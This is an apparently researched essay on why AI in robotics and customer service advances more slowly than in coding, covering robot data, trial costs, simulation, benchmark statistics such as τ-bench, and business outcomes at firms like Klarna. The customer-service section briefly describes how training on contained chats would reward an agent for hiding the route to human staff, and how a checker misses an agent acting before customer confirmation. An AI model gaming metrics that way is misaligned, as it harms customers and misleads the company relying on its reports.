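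*EgoScale* (2026) is better evidence because it tested real robots. The researchers trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video. At each step, the robots' average task scores rose as the models' error in predicting human movements fell, and the researchers saw no sign of diminishing returns. Still, 20,000 hours is only about 2.3 years of video. The results can't show whether the trend would continue up to 100,000 years, which is more than ten thousand times as much.

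Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics thinks it is fundamentally wrong to assume that more training data is the answer. Hurst argues that it is easy to build a robot that looks like a person but far harder to build one that moves like one, and expects it to take another ten years for robots to do useful work in homes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in January 2026 that no humanoid company knows how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. LeCun thinks the approaches that worked for language don't work for robotics, however much data they are given.

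π0.7 is evidence against LeCun's objection if he meant that language-style training can't produce any new skill, because the model recombined things it had learned well enough to fold shirts on an unfamiliar machine. The objection holds up better as the weaker claim that imitation produces reliable behaviour only near what the model has seen. LeCun has long argued that machines need to predict how the world will respond to their actions, and π0.7 already uses a little of that idea through its generated pictures. Those pictures were critical to its success on one task that reversed the training data, moving food from the microwave back to the fridge.

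Several experiments suggest that counting hours is the wrong way to measure robot data. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) independently varied the number of objects in the training data, from 1 to 16, and the number of demonstrations of each. In a rubbish-disposal task, halving the demonstrations made a noticeable difference with 4 objects but almost none with 16. A review of such studies in *Teach and Grow* (2026) likewise finds that variety is often worth more than repeated examples of the same situation.

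Ai and colleagues ran a similar test on π0.7. They trained one version without the 20% of the data that contained the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The version without the varied tasks did much worse on new tasks, even though both had the same amount of data. A hundred hours of unfamiliar jobs could therefore help much more than another thousand hours of towel folding. But developers then have to keep finding new homes, objects and tasks, which is more work than leaving an operator at the same table.

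Better methods can also make existing recordings more useful. The π0.7 researchers sorted their laundry data by speed and quality and trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of it. With ordinary training, the model could get worse as they added poorer recordings. When they labelled each recording with its speed, quality and mistakes, the model kept improving as they added data, because they could then ask it for fast, high-quality work. A company that labels its recordings this way can use many of the clumsy demonstrations it has paid for and would otherwise throw away.

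Precision may be a harder limit. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) trained models on three tasks, including fitting a peg into a hole, with computer programs supplying the demonstrations. At a fixed precision, failures fell as a power of the amount of data, as in the scaling laws for other kinds of AI. But the data needed for a given success rate followed

log N = A + B/(P − c)

where N is the number of demonstrations, P is the error that the task allows, A and B are constants, and c is a limit that belongs to the system and doesn't depend on the success rate. Suppose c is 1 millimetre and tightening the allowed error from 5 millimetres to 3 takes ten times as much data. Going from 3 to 2 then takes another hundred times as much, and from 2 to 1.5 another ten thousand times. At 1 millimetre, no amount is enough.

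If the same relationship holds for real robots, data and hardware complement each other. A more accurate arm or a sharper camera would presumably lower c, and could reduce the number of demonstrations needed by more than any company could afford to record. Better hands are a likely source of such gains. Newman notes that some robot hands have as many joints as a human hand, but none matches its combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability.

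## Robot trials: real time, breakage and the limits of simulation

Small errors build up in robots trained only by imitation, just as they do in driving models. According to Physical Intelligence, this is why it is fairly easy to get a vision-language-action model to succeed some of the time but quite hard to make it reliable. Practice helps because the robot learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to, but each attempt takes place in the physical world.

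### The steps of a trial

In a robot trial, someone sets out the objects, the robot acts, and someone judges the result, puts everything back and repairs anything that broke. "One minute of data takes one minute of real time," the roboticist Brendan Tidd told Radcliffe and Green (2026). Each attempt also changes the starting conditions for the next. A developer can run many robots at once, but the other steps usually need people.

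Resets can take longer than the attempts. In *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), Physical Intelligence reports that two hours of work training a robot to plug in an Ethernet cable produced only 15 minutes of robot data. Resets and other overhead took up the rest. A robot that moved twice as fast would have saved less than eight minutes of the two hours.

Adding robots helps a lot if enough people are available to look after them. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 two-armed robots practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box from 10:37 until 18:30, with an hour's break for the operators' lunch. They made 9,834 attempts, or about 24 a minute. Operators judged each attempt and reset the scene. If this took one person a minute per attempt, it would have occupied about 24 people.

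The fleet's 30 faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time, though one day of practice can't show how the joints would hold up over months. Nineteen of the faults began with a computer or network problem. On average, only about 65 of the 96 robots were acting at any moment, so the robots were paused for nearly a third of the time, mostly for reasons other than faults.

The researchers also estimated that the fleet would have made only a third as many attempts if every update to the model had waited for one attempt from each robot. The fast robots would have kept waiting for the slowest one.

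Developers can save some labour by choosing two tasks that undo each other. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, built a small arm that puts a cube in a tray and then takes it out again. In 51 minutes of robot time, failed attempts took up 27% to 36% of the time the arm spent on the tasks, depending on the rule for when to call a person. A failed attempt could run to the 48-second limit, while successes in an early session took 18 to 40 seconds. A person also had to fetch cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach. This approach works only for tasks that a robot can reverse, which excludes tasks such as making espresso.

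A robot trial doesn't have to cost much more than a long coding attempt. A ten-minute trial takes about $3.30 of labor at $20 an hour. At the $8,500 a month that Agility assumes for its Digit robot, ten minutes of a machine on a single daily shift costs about $8. The total is a little over $11, against the $7.50 that Erdil and colleagues' figures imply for a coding attempt. But a coding lab can start thousands of attempts at once by renting more chips, while a robot lab has to buy, install and staff a machine for each trial it runs at the same time. The number of machines and the length of each trial therefore limit robot practice well before the cost of a single trial does.

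### Reinforcement learning on real robots

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence trained a model on its own attempts at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. The model first learned from demonstrations. Robots then attempted each task, a person marked the attempts as successes or failures, and on some tasks an expert took over at times to correct a mistake. From these records, a second model learned to predict how many steps remained until success. The researchers used its predictions to score each movement:

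advantage = steps left before − steps taken − steps left after

Suppose the second model predicts 500 remaining steps, and after the robot takes 50, it predicts 440 instead of the expected 450. The advantage is 10, so the movement went better than expected. The robot's model then trained on both good and bad movements, with those that had a high advantage labeled "positive". During real work the developers always give the model the "positive" label, which makes it produce the better movements.

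Practice more than doubled how many espressos and varied laundry items the robots completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success passed 90% on every task except varied laundry, and the developers ran the espresso task for 13 hours straight. The espresso training used 843 attempts, about half of them with corrections. If each attempt had lasted the full 200 seconds allowed in the tests, the practice would have taken about 47 hours.

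Box assembly needed more attempts, in two rounds of 960 shared between three robots. If each attempt took ten minutes, both rounds together would take 320 hours of robot time. Boxes completed per hour fell after the first round and rose to twice the starting level after the second, so a developer who stopped after the first would have concluded that practice made the robots worse.

A lighter method needs less practice but improves only part of a task. In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues left Physical Intelligence's large model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust its movements during the hardest 5 to 20 seconds, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw. They ran 400 to 1,000 attempts on each of four tasks, collecting 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task. The robot became up to three times as fast at these stages, and its success rate on a screw task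 rose from 20% to 65%. On a task with an Ethernet cable, half of its attempts were faster than any of the human demonstrations. Success rates were lower when the robot did the whole task, because errors from earlier stages carried over.

Practice can also improve one model at several tasks at once. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea. Sixteen robots collected about 60 hours of practice in 4 hours. The model's average score reached 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a model that had only imitated demonstrations. However, training on older recordings, including failed attempts, had already raised the score to 0.88, so the new practice added only 0.07. Scores on the long tasks included partial credit for each step, so their average of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of attempts succeeded.

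The 96-robot study shows most clearly what a larger budget can buy. Before practice, the model packed the phone box correctly 79.2% of the time. Its success rate fell after practice with eight robots, but rose to 86.7% with 16 and 98.3% with 96. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so the larger fleets collected more data. The researchers trained the model to copy successful attempts, giving more weight to moments that resembled recent failures. They suspect that a small fleet's successes are not varied enough to include moments like those in its failures. The result covers one task on one type of robot, and people had already spent time demonstrating the task and correcting the robots.

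More practice doesn't always help. In *HELP* (2026), repeated rounds of training raised success rates above 90% on three of four tasks, but the rate for opening a refrigerator stalled at 80%. The researchers think the camera's view and the robot's mechanics probably limited it.

### Why simulation suits walking better than handling

A simulator runs a trial as a calculation, moving time forward in tiny steps and working out the forces and positions at each one. It can automatically check whether the trial succeeded and reset for the next one.

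In *SafeExplorer* (2026), the main training of a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot, took about 12 hours on four ordinary processor cores. It would have taken 44 hours on a real robot. The researchers had first trained a separate program to recover the robot's balance. The version they used had trained for the equivalent of about 14 hours on a real robot. In that time the simulated robot fell 5,469 times, or about once every 9 seconds, and a real one would have needed many repairs.

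No simulator matches the world exactly, so developers often vary the simulated friction, weights and motor responses from run to run. The robot then has to learn movements that work across a range of conditions, which should include the real ones. This works well for walking because a few hard feet touch the ground, the developer knows the robot's weight and shape, and a robot that slips a little can often recover with its next step. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) credits simulated training with the widespread industrial use of four-legged and humanoid robots.

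Handling depends much more on getting contact exactly right. A two-fingered grip holds an object only if

2 · μ · F ≥ W

where W is the object's weight, F is the force with which each finger squeezes, and μ measures the friction between finger and object. A 200-gram glass weighs about 2 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger has to squeeze with at least 2 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ is only 0.25, the grip needs 4, and a robot that learned to use 2 will drop it. Varying the friction in training teaches the robot to squeeze hard enough for the slipperiest case, but that may crush something fragile.

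Soft and sticky objects are even harder to simulate. A shirt can crumple in many ways, and *Fail2Progress* (2025) reports that the mismatch between a real object's shape and its simulated copy is particularly large for deformable objects. How well tape sticks depends on dust and pressure. Developers can measure real contacts and adjust the simulator to match, but *TDC* (2026) points out that simplified contact models can't fully capture real contact.

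The robot's parts also differ from their simulated versions. *Closing the Reality Gap* explains that a simulator contains the exact position of everything, while a real robot has to work from noisy camera images. Real joints also have slack, and real motors respond late. A finger that responds a fraction of a second late may push the object away.

With enough work, developers can simulate almost any of these materials. *VIRAL* (2025) gives the examples of scooping rice, picking up noodles with tongs and cutting garlic. But developers have to tune the properties of each material, and doing that for the huge variety of real materials may take more effort than collecting real data.

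### Testing the explanation

The same companies work on walking and on handling objects, often with the same robots and the same investors' money. One humanoid has beaten Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres, while Unitree's founder admits that its factory robots do only simple assembly. Total spending can't explain that difference, but cheap simulated trials could if they help more with walking than with handling.

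But walking is easier in other ways too. A fall is easy to detect, the goal hardly changes from place to place, and walking doesn't need delicate fingertips. *SafeExplorer* also cites earlier work in which a robot trained for only about 20 minutes in the real world. If so little real practice can be enough, the ease of simulating walking can't be the only reason it improved first.

Several recent projects offer a better test by making handling trials quicker and easier to run. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a model that practised opening a drawer in simulation, with 20 real demonstrations, did better in the real world than one trained on 200 real demonstrations alone. The simulator, which served four tasks, took about one working day to build, while recording the 200 drawer demonstrations took two. The simulated practice could also run overnight.

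Simulation is starting to work even for cloth. Thin fabric tends to pass through a simulated gripper, which produces movements that a real robot can't carry out. *SimWeaver* (2026) deals with this by switching off collisions between layers of cloth close to the gripper's jaws and untangling the fabric before it leaves that area. Robots trained this way could handle real cloth without any real training data. Telrandhe and Sharma describe OmniReset, a project that takes advantage of how easily a simulation can be reset to start attempts from as many different situations as possible. Its robots learned to retry after a failure, and did so on real hardware without further training.

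Other developers replace the physics program with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from such a model raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. On a task with a laptop, success rose from 22% to 68%.

These results contradict the view that handling can't be simulated. They still support the broader idea that progress is fast when trials are easy to run, because handling improved once its trials were. They also suggest that neglect of simulation caused part of the delay, and *Closing the Reality Gap* calls its potential for dexterous hands "currently underrated". But each project covers only a few tasks, and a robot that succeeds 75% of the time isn't ready for paid work.

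### The cost of measuring reliability

Developers also need trials to find out whether a change has helped. Suppose an old model succeeds 90% of the time and a new one 95%. With the usual thresholds, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of trials each model needs is about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives 432, and a slightly more exact version gives 435. At three minutes a trial, that is about 22 hours for each model. Large improvements are much cheaper to detect: about 15 trials each would be enough for a jump from 20% to 65%.

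The better the robots get, the longer the tests become. Each row below compares two models, one of which fails half as often as the other:

| Failure rates | Trials for each model | Robot time for both, at three minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 435 | 44 hours |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 | 230 hours |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | about 23,500 | 2,350 hours |

A fleet of 96 robots working at the pace of the phone-packing run could finish the first of these tests in under 40 minutes, but people would still have to judge and reset 870 trials. Most researchers run far fewer trials. The 98.3% success rate for phone packing comes from 120 trials on two robots that were not used in training. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 94% to 99.5%, so the failure rate is uncertain by a factor of more than ten.

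Shared evaluations are meant to make such tests cheaper and easier to compare. *X2Real* (2026) notes that results are hard to reproduce because institutions use different robots, rooms and procedures. *RoboDojo* (2026) addresses this with a standard set-up and a standard way to reset each scene. Running 180 trials across 18 tasks took 202 minutes, or about 67 seconds per trial including the reset. That is quick, but ten trials per task are too few to separate good models from very good ones, because a model that succeeds 90% of the time will pass all ten about a third of the time.

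*RoboArena* (2025) spreads testing across many evaluators in different places, who compare two models at a time. This covers a much wider range of tasks and rooms than one lab could. The comparisons show which model is better, but both might still be too unreliable to use.

Better statistics can also reduce the number of trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a method that lets the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The method can also count partial progress as well as complete success. It cut the number of trials by up to 70% compared with fixed-size tests, which at best would reduce the 435 trials to about 130.

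A demonstration video may show a single trial, and Newman warns that it could be the one success in 100 attempts. A robot that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in that many attempts. Newman adds that the company may have arranged the scene to avoid difficulties, and that editing can make the robot look faster. Newman considers public contests such as the World Humanoid Robot Games more informative because companies can't pick which attempts people see. Videos from the latest games showed impressive feats and many spectacular failures.

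### Deployed robots with narrow jobs

Robots in paid work usually do one job at a fixed station, with a person ready to help remotely. Material that Physical Intelligence (2026) published with two customers includes a continuous video of a robot packing online orders in a warehouse for a full shift. The robot, which belongs to a company called Ultra, worked with 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, a person was in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One remote worker could then look after at most about 28 such robots, and fewer in practice because several would sometimes need help at once.

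The companies reported the figure themselves, and it covers a single shift. It also doesn't measure success per item, so it isn't directly comparable with the roughly 99.4% implied for Ambi's package sorters. Ultra's robots handle soft packaging and many kinds of product, while Ambi's machines repeat almost the same movement with each package.

The second customer, Weave, runs laundry-folding robots in a San Francisco laundromat. The clothes vary in size and fabric, and remote specialists intervene when a fold goes wrong. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's early training, the robots had 42% fewer repeated missed grasps per load, and the specialists intervened half as often.

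## Customer service: when it is unclear whether the problem was solved

Robots improve slowly partly because recordings are scarce and every attempt takes real time. Customer service has neither problem. Large companies hold millions of transcripts of staff answering customers, and practice conversations are cheap. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) paid about 38 cents for an AI agent to handle one retail customer and 23 cents for another model to play the customer. The total, 61 cents, is about a twentieth of the cost of a ten-minute robot trial.

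Buyers are spending heavily too. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 service leaders in the spring and found that their AI spending had risen 38% while their overall budgets had grown 2%. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 when a person handles it and pennies when an AI agent does. It counts dozens of companies working on the problem, together worth more than $30 billion.

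Data, easily run trials and money have not been enough to make AI for customer service advance about as fast as AI for coding. Customer service transcripts don't include a test of whether the work succeeded, as many coding projects do. A chat can end because the problem is solved or because the customer has given up, and the last message may look the same either way.

### A refund request, step by step

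In one simulated task in τ-bench, from the AI company Sierra, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent starts with the store's written policy, which allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so it can't do both the return and the exchange.

The agent then finds her account by name and postcode, confirms that the order has arrived, and looks up the prices of other beds and chairs. Returning the bottle would save her $54.04 and the exchange would save her $41.64. She wants whichever saves more, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent tells her, asks her to confirm, and then uses a software tool to request the return, with the order number, the item and the card to refund. She has no more questions, and the chat closes.

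The store's software blocks some mistakes, such as a refund to a card that isn't on the account, but the agent has to avoid the rest itself. Yao and colleagues examined 36 conversations in which an agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had failed. In 55% of them, the agent gave the customer wrong or incomplete information or entered a wrong detail into a tool. In 25% it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in 19% it dealt with only part of the request.

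The researchers could sort these failures because they had written down the right outcome of every task in advance. A real store has no such list. If an agent there exchanged the bed and chair without mentioning the bigger saving, the store's records would still show a polite conversation, a completed exchange and a closed chat.

### Resolution, containment and deflection

A case is resolved if the customer's problem is solved. It is contained if the conversation ends without reaching a member of staff. It is deflected if the customer would otherwise have contacted a person but doesn't. A company can measure containment from its records. To measure resolution, it has to find out what happened to the customer afterwards, and to measure deflection, it has to estimate what the customer would have done without the AI.

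Suppose 1,000 customers ask an AI agent for refunds, with these results:

| What happened | Chats | Contained? | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solved the problem | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| The customer gave up | 100 | Yes | No |
| The customer phoned the next day | 70 | Yes | No |
| The agent granted a refund that the policy forbids | 30 | Yes | The customer would say so, the company wouldn't |
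| The agent handed the case to a person | 300 | No | Not by the AI |

The containment rate is 70%, but the agent properly resolved only 50% of the cases. 630 customers never reached a person. If 150 of them would have found the answer on a help page anyway, the agent deflected 480.

The difference affects the company's financial return. Say a call to staff costs $5, the AI vendor charges 99 cents for each contained chat, and each wrong refund costs $54.04, the price of the water bottle. If all 630 customers would otherwise have called, the company saves $3,150. It pays the vendor $693 and loses about $1,621 in wrong refunds. That leaves $836, including $500 saved because some customers gave up instead of calling. If some of them stop shopping there, the company could easily lose money while its containment rate stays at 70%.

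### Who does the counting

Several vendors charge per resolution and use their own software to count the resolutions. Intercom, which sells customer service software, began charging 99 cents per resolution for its Fin agent in 2023. It counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help, so the count could include customers who left exasperated as well as those who left satisfied. Zendesk, a competitor that began charging by outcome in 2024, waits for 72 hours of inactivity and then uses a language model to judge the conversation. This should catch obvious failures, but the transcript doesn't show whether the refund arrived or whether the customer phoned instead.

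Charging per resolution gives vendors a good reason to improve their agents, because they earn nothing when the agent hands a case to a person. But they may also earn a fee when a customer gives up. Julie Geller of Info-Tech Research Group told the trade publication CX Dive that companies too often mistake containment for success.

The same mistake can spoil training. A developer who treats all 700 contained chats in the example as successes trains on 200 failures as if they were successes. Reinforcement learning would then reward whatever keeps customers away from staff, such as making the option to speak to a person hard to find.

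A company can check better by seeing whether the customer makes contact again within a week, or by having people review a sample of chats. It can also randomly send some customers straight to staff and compare the two groups' later complaints, refunds and purchases. But these checks take time or money. At $5 for a five-minute review, as in the earlier example, checking a conversation costs about eight times as much as running it.

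### Simulated customers and repeated success

τ-bench avoids the problem by inventing the whole business. Its retail store has 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and an airline adds another 50 tasks. A language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions that allow only one correct outcome under the policy. Afterwards a program compares the final database with the correct one and looks for required facts in the agent's messages. In Mei Davis's case, the bottle's return has to be the only change, and the agent must have mentioned both 54.04 and 41.64.

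This check is quick and costs almost nothing to run, but it misses some failures. An agent that returned the bottle before Davis confirmed would break the store's policy and still pass.

A company also needs its agent to give the right answer each time someone makes the same request. Yao and colleagues measured this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it makes n attempts and succeeds in c of them, the estimate for that task is

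pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. With 9 successes in 10 attempts, pass^2 is 36/45, or 80%. Coding researchers often use pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense for a programmer who can run several attempts and keep one that passes the tests. A customer service agent usually gets one attempt per customer.

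If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at a task, it will succeed eight times in a row 43% of the time (0.9⁸) and will almost always succeed at least once in eight attempts. The 43% assumes that every task is equally hard. If the agent always solved 90% of the tasks and never solved the others, its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, would be 90%. GPT-4o averaged 61% on the retail tasks in 2024. If those tasks had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was nearly 25%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. A company could send those kinds of requests to staff if it could identify them.

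### Scores on newer tests

When τ-bench came out, the best results were GPT-4o's 61% on the retail tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. Researchers have since added harder tasks. *τ²-Bench* (2025) introduced technical support for a phone company, where the customer also has to take steps, such as changing a setting on the phone. It has 114 of these tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model scored 98.7% on them.

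Banking has proved much harder. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the agent no longer receives the policy at the start and has to find the relevant parts among 698 documents. Some of its tools appear only in those documents, so it has to find them there before it can use them. *Learning on the Job* (July 2026) put the best published success rate at around 25% for a single attempt. Even when given the necessary documents, the best models succeeded only about 40% of the time.

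Some of the failures therefore come from not finding the policy, but applying it correctly is the bigger difficulty. This is evidence that poor measurement isn't the only problem, because the agents fail here even though a program can check the result. The scores may already be out of date, because developers have since released several stronger models.

*τ^τ-Bench* (2026) has an AI developer build the service agent. In some of its 53 tasks, the developer can learn part of the requirements only by asking a simulated client. In ten tasks, the developer has to discover faults in the client's software. A complete run includes 3,365 scored customer conversations, far more than a company could cheaply stage with people.

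### What a simulated customer leaves out

People are harder for an agent to help than simulated customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing the customers in all 165 original τ-bench tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with the leading simulated customers.

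The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of messages from people. Almost half of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of messages from people. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a person might just ask for help with a return. People were more likely to blame the agent when they were annoyed.

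The participants were paid to finish the conversation, so even this experiment leaves out much of what makes real customer service difficult. A real customer may abandon the chat, lie about a damaged parcel, or come back a week later because the refund never arrived.

Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. If 63.6% of the conversations passed, the participants' judgments differed from the check's results in nearly half of all conversations.

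Neither the program's judgment nor the customer's is always right. The program marks an agent wrong for finding a different but acceptable solution, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks. A customer may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. Using a language model as judge, as Zendesk does, doesn't solve the problem either. In the experiment, GPT-5.1 rated the quality of the conversations higher than people did, but was slightly less likely to judge that the agent had completed the task.

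Average scores can also hide differences between customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 percentage points, though that comparison included only 22 speakers of the vernacular. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. The agent is old, so the size of the gap may have changed, but a benchmark with one type of simulated customer wouldn't reveal such a gap.

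### Returns and staffing

*AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders in July and August 2026. Only 4% (about 11) said AI had delivered the return they expected. Allowing for chance, the true share could be about 2% to 7%.

The other 96% didn't necessarily lose money, since a company that hoped to halve its costs but saved a tenth would count as a disappointment. In another survey, Gartner (2026) found that 24% of service leaders had shown positive financial returns across their uses of AI. CX Dive reports a third Gartner study, in which about a quarter of 432 separate uses made money, another quarter lost money and 11% broke even. The leaders didn't know the financial result for 42% of the uses. A company that can't tell whether its AI solved customers' problems will also struggle to estimate what the solutions were worth.

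Staff cuts are modest. In *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026), 21% of the 275 leaders said their organisations had cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over the previous 18 months. If the others cut nobody because of AI, the average cut across all the organisations is about 3.5%. Gartner (2025) found that 20% of 321 leaders reported such cuts in October 2025, so the share barely changed while AI models improved a great deal.

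Job cuts understate AI's effect on staffing, because companies can also shrink their service workforce without layoffs. In the 2026 survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving service staff to other parts of the business. In the 2025 survey, 55% said they were handling more customers with about the same number of staff. But 7% of leaders in the 2026 survey had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to. Gartner (2026) also said in February that the wider economy had influenced most recent cuts, so leaders may be attributing too much to AI.

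Savings are hard to find because service departments spend so much on AI. They invested a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets in it, the most of the ten business functions that Gartner compared. For a department with a budget of $10 million, that is $1.2 million. If 70% of the budget goes on pay, the average staff cut of 16.7% would save about $1.17 million a year, slightly less than the department spent on AI, and most departments have made no cut.

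### Customers who avoid the chatbot

An AI agent can't resolve cases that never reach it. In early 2026, Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers, including people buying for businesses. 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot if offered one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with customer service. If a company's chatbot gets 7% of contacts and resolves half of them, it removes 3.5% of the work.

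Customers don't object to AI itself. For their latest problem, they were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports that half said generative AI makes service easier. But 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a person, and only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

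Eric Keller of Gartner attributes the disappointing results less to the technology than to a failure to match what customers expect. *Where will call center workers go* blames the technology, though it also mentions customers' preference for people. The two explanations are hard to separate, because many customers avoid chatbots that have failed them. The banking scores suggest that the technology was still a serious limit in mid-2026, at least for complicated policies. Better agents won't bring customers back immediately, because most people who have had a bad experience won't be using them when they improve.

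### Call centre jobs

Call centre employment has fallen, but only slightly so far. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that call centres worldwide employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, after no year-on-year falls between 2009 and 2024.

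The decline coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but that alone is weak evidence that chatbots caused it. Revelio Labs also compared call centre jobs with other office jobs in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, after which call centre employment stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing. This makes a general economic slowdown a less likely cause, but there could be others, such as better websites and apps that let customers solve problems themselves.

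Employment has grown so far in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports, from industry figures, that the country's contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Hiring might have been faster without AI, but AI may also be making workers abroad more useful to foreign companies. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier.

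### AI that assists staff

The strongest evidence that AI improves customer service comes from a system that left people in charge. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 human support agents who worked for a company selling business software. An AI model trained on earlier chats suggested replies during each conversation, and the agents could use, edit or ignore them. The company introduced the system to different groups at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it.

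Agents with the AI resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. (Some reports still quote 14%, from an earlier version of the study.) Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, becoming both faster and better. The most experienced and skilled became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the AI did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no AI. This is probably because the model had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed on some of their methods.

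The millions of transcripts are still valuable, because they contain enough good examples for a model to suggest useful replies. A person who knows the customer's case can reject the bad suggestions, but an AI agent working alone has no such check. The study is less conclusive than a randomised trial because the company chose who got the system and when. It also covered only one company and an early model. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, where people had little experience but the AI still had enough examples to learn from.

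Verizon, the US phone company, has taken a similar approach on a larger scale. In 2025 it reported that sales through its service staff had risen nearly 40% since it gave them an assistant built with Google. The assistant answers staff questions from about 15,000 internal documents, which leaves staff more time to sell. Sales are easier to count than solved problems, but Verizon didn't report a comparison group, so some of the increase may have come from other changes, such as new incentives or training for staff.

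### Klarna and Airbnb

The Swedish payments company Klarna became the best-known example of replacing service staff with AI. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. The fall in repeat inquiries is the most persuasive of these figures, because customers who give up in a chat often make contact again.

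The figure of 700 agents is an estimate of work, not a count of people who lost their jobs. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, the figure implies about three minutes of human work per conversation. Klarna also said customers finished in under two minutes on average, down from 11, so the estimate is plausible if staff used to handle several chats at once, but it depends on how Klarna converted chats into hours.

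In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. It kept the AI assistant and went on expanding its use, though some coverage treated the change as the end of the experiment. That November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents. Klarna had given up only the idea that AI could handle nearly everything at acceptable quality. In the assistant's first month, the company had reported satisfaction scores on a par with those of human agents, so such scores didn't rule out a quality problem.

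Airbnb expanded more cautiously, first giving its AI agent to half of its US users. In May 2025 it said the agent had reduced the number of people who needed a human agent by 15%. Airbnb could compare users who had the agent with those who didn't, so the 15% is better evidence of deflection than a containment rate would be, but it doesn't show how many of the users who didn't go to a human agent had their problem solved. By February 2026 the company said the agent was resolving about a third of customer service issues in North America without a person.

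## Agents inside companies: missing context, access and changed routines

A customer service agent usually starts with a written policy and then gets thousands of similar requests. Elsewhere in a company, many tasks come up less often, and the people who do them have never written down all the rules they follow.

### Matching an invoice to a contract

Suppose a cleaning firm bills a factory $12,400 for 400 hours of work, or $31 an hour. An agent in the factory's accounts department has to decide whether to pay.

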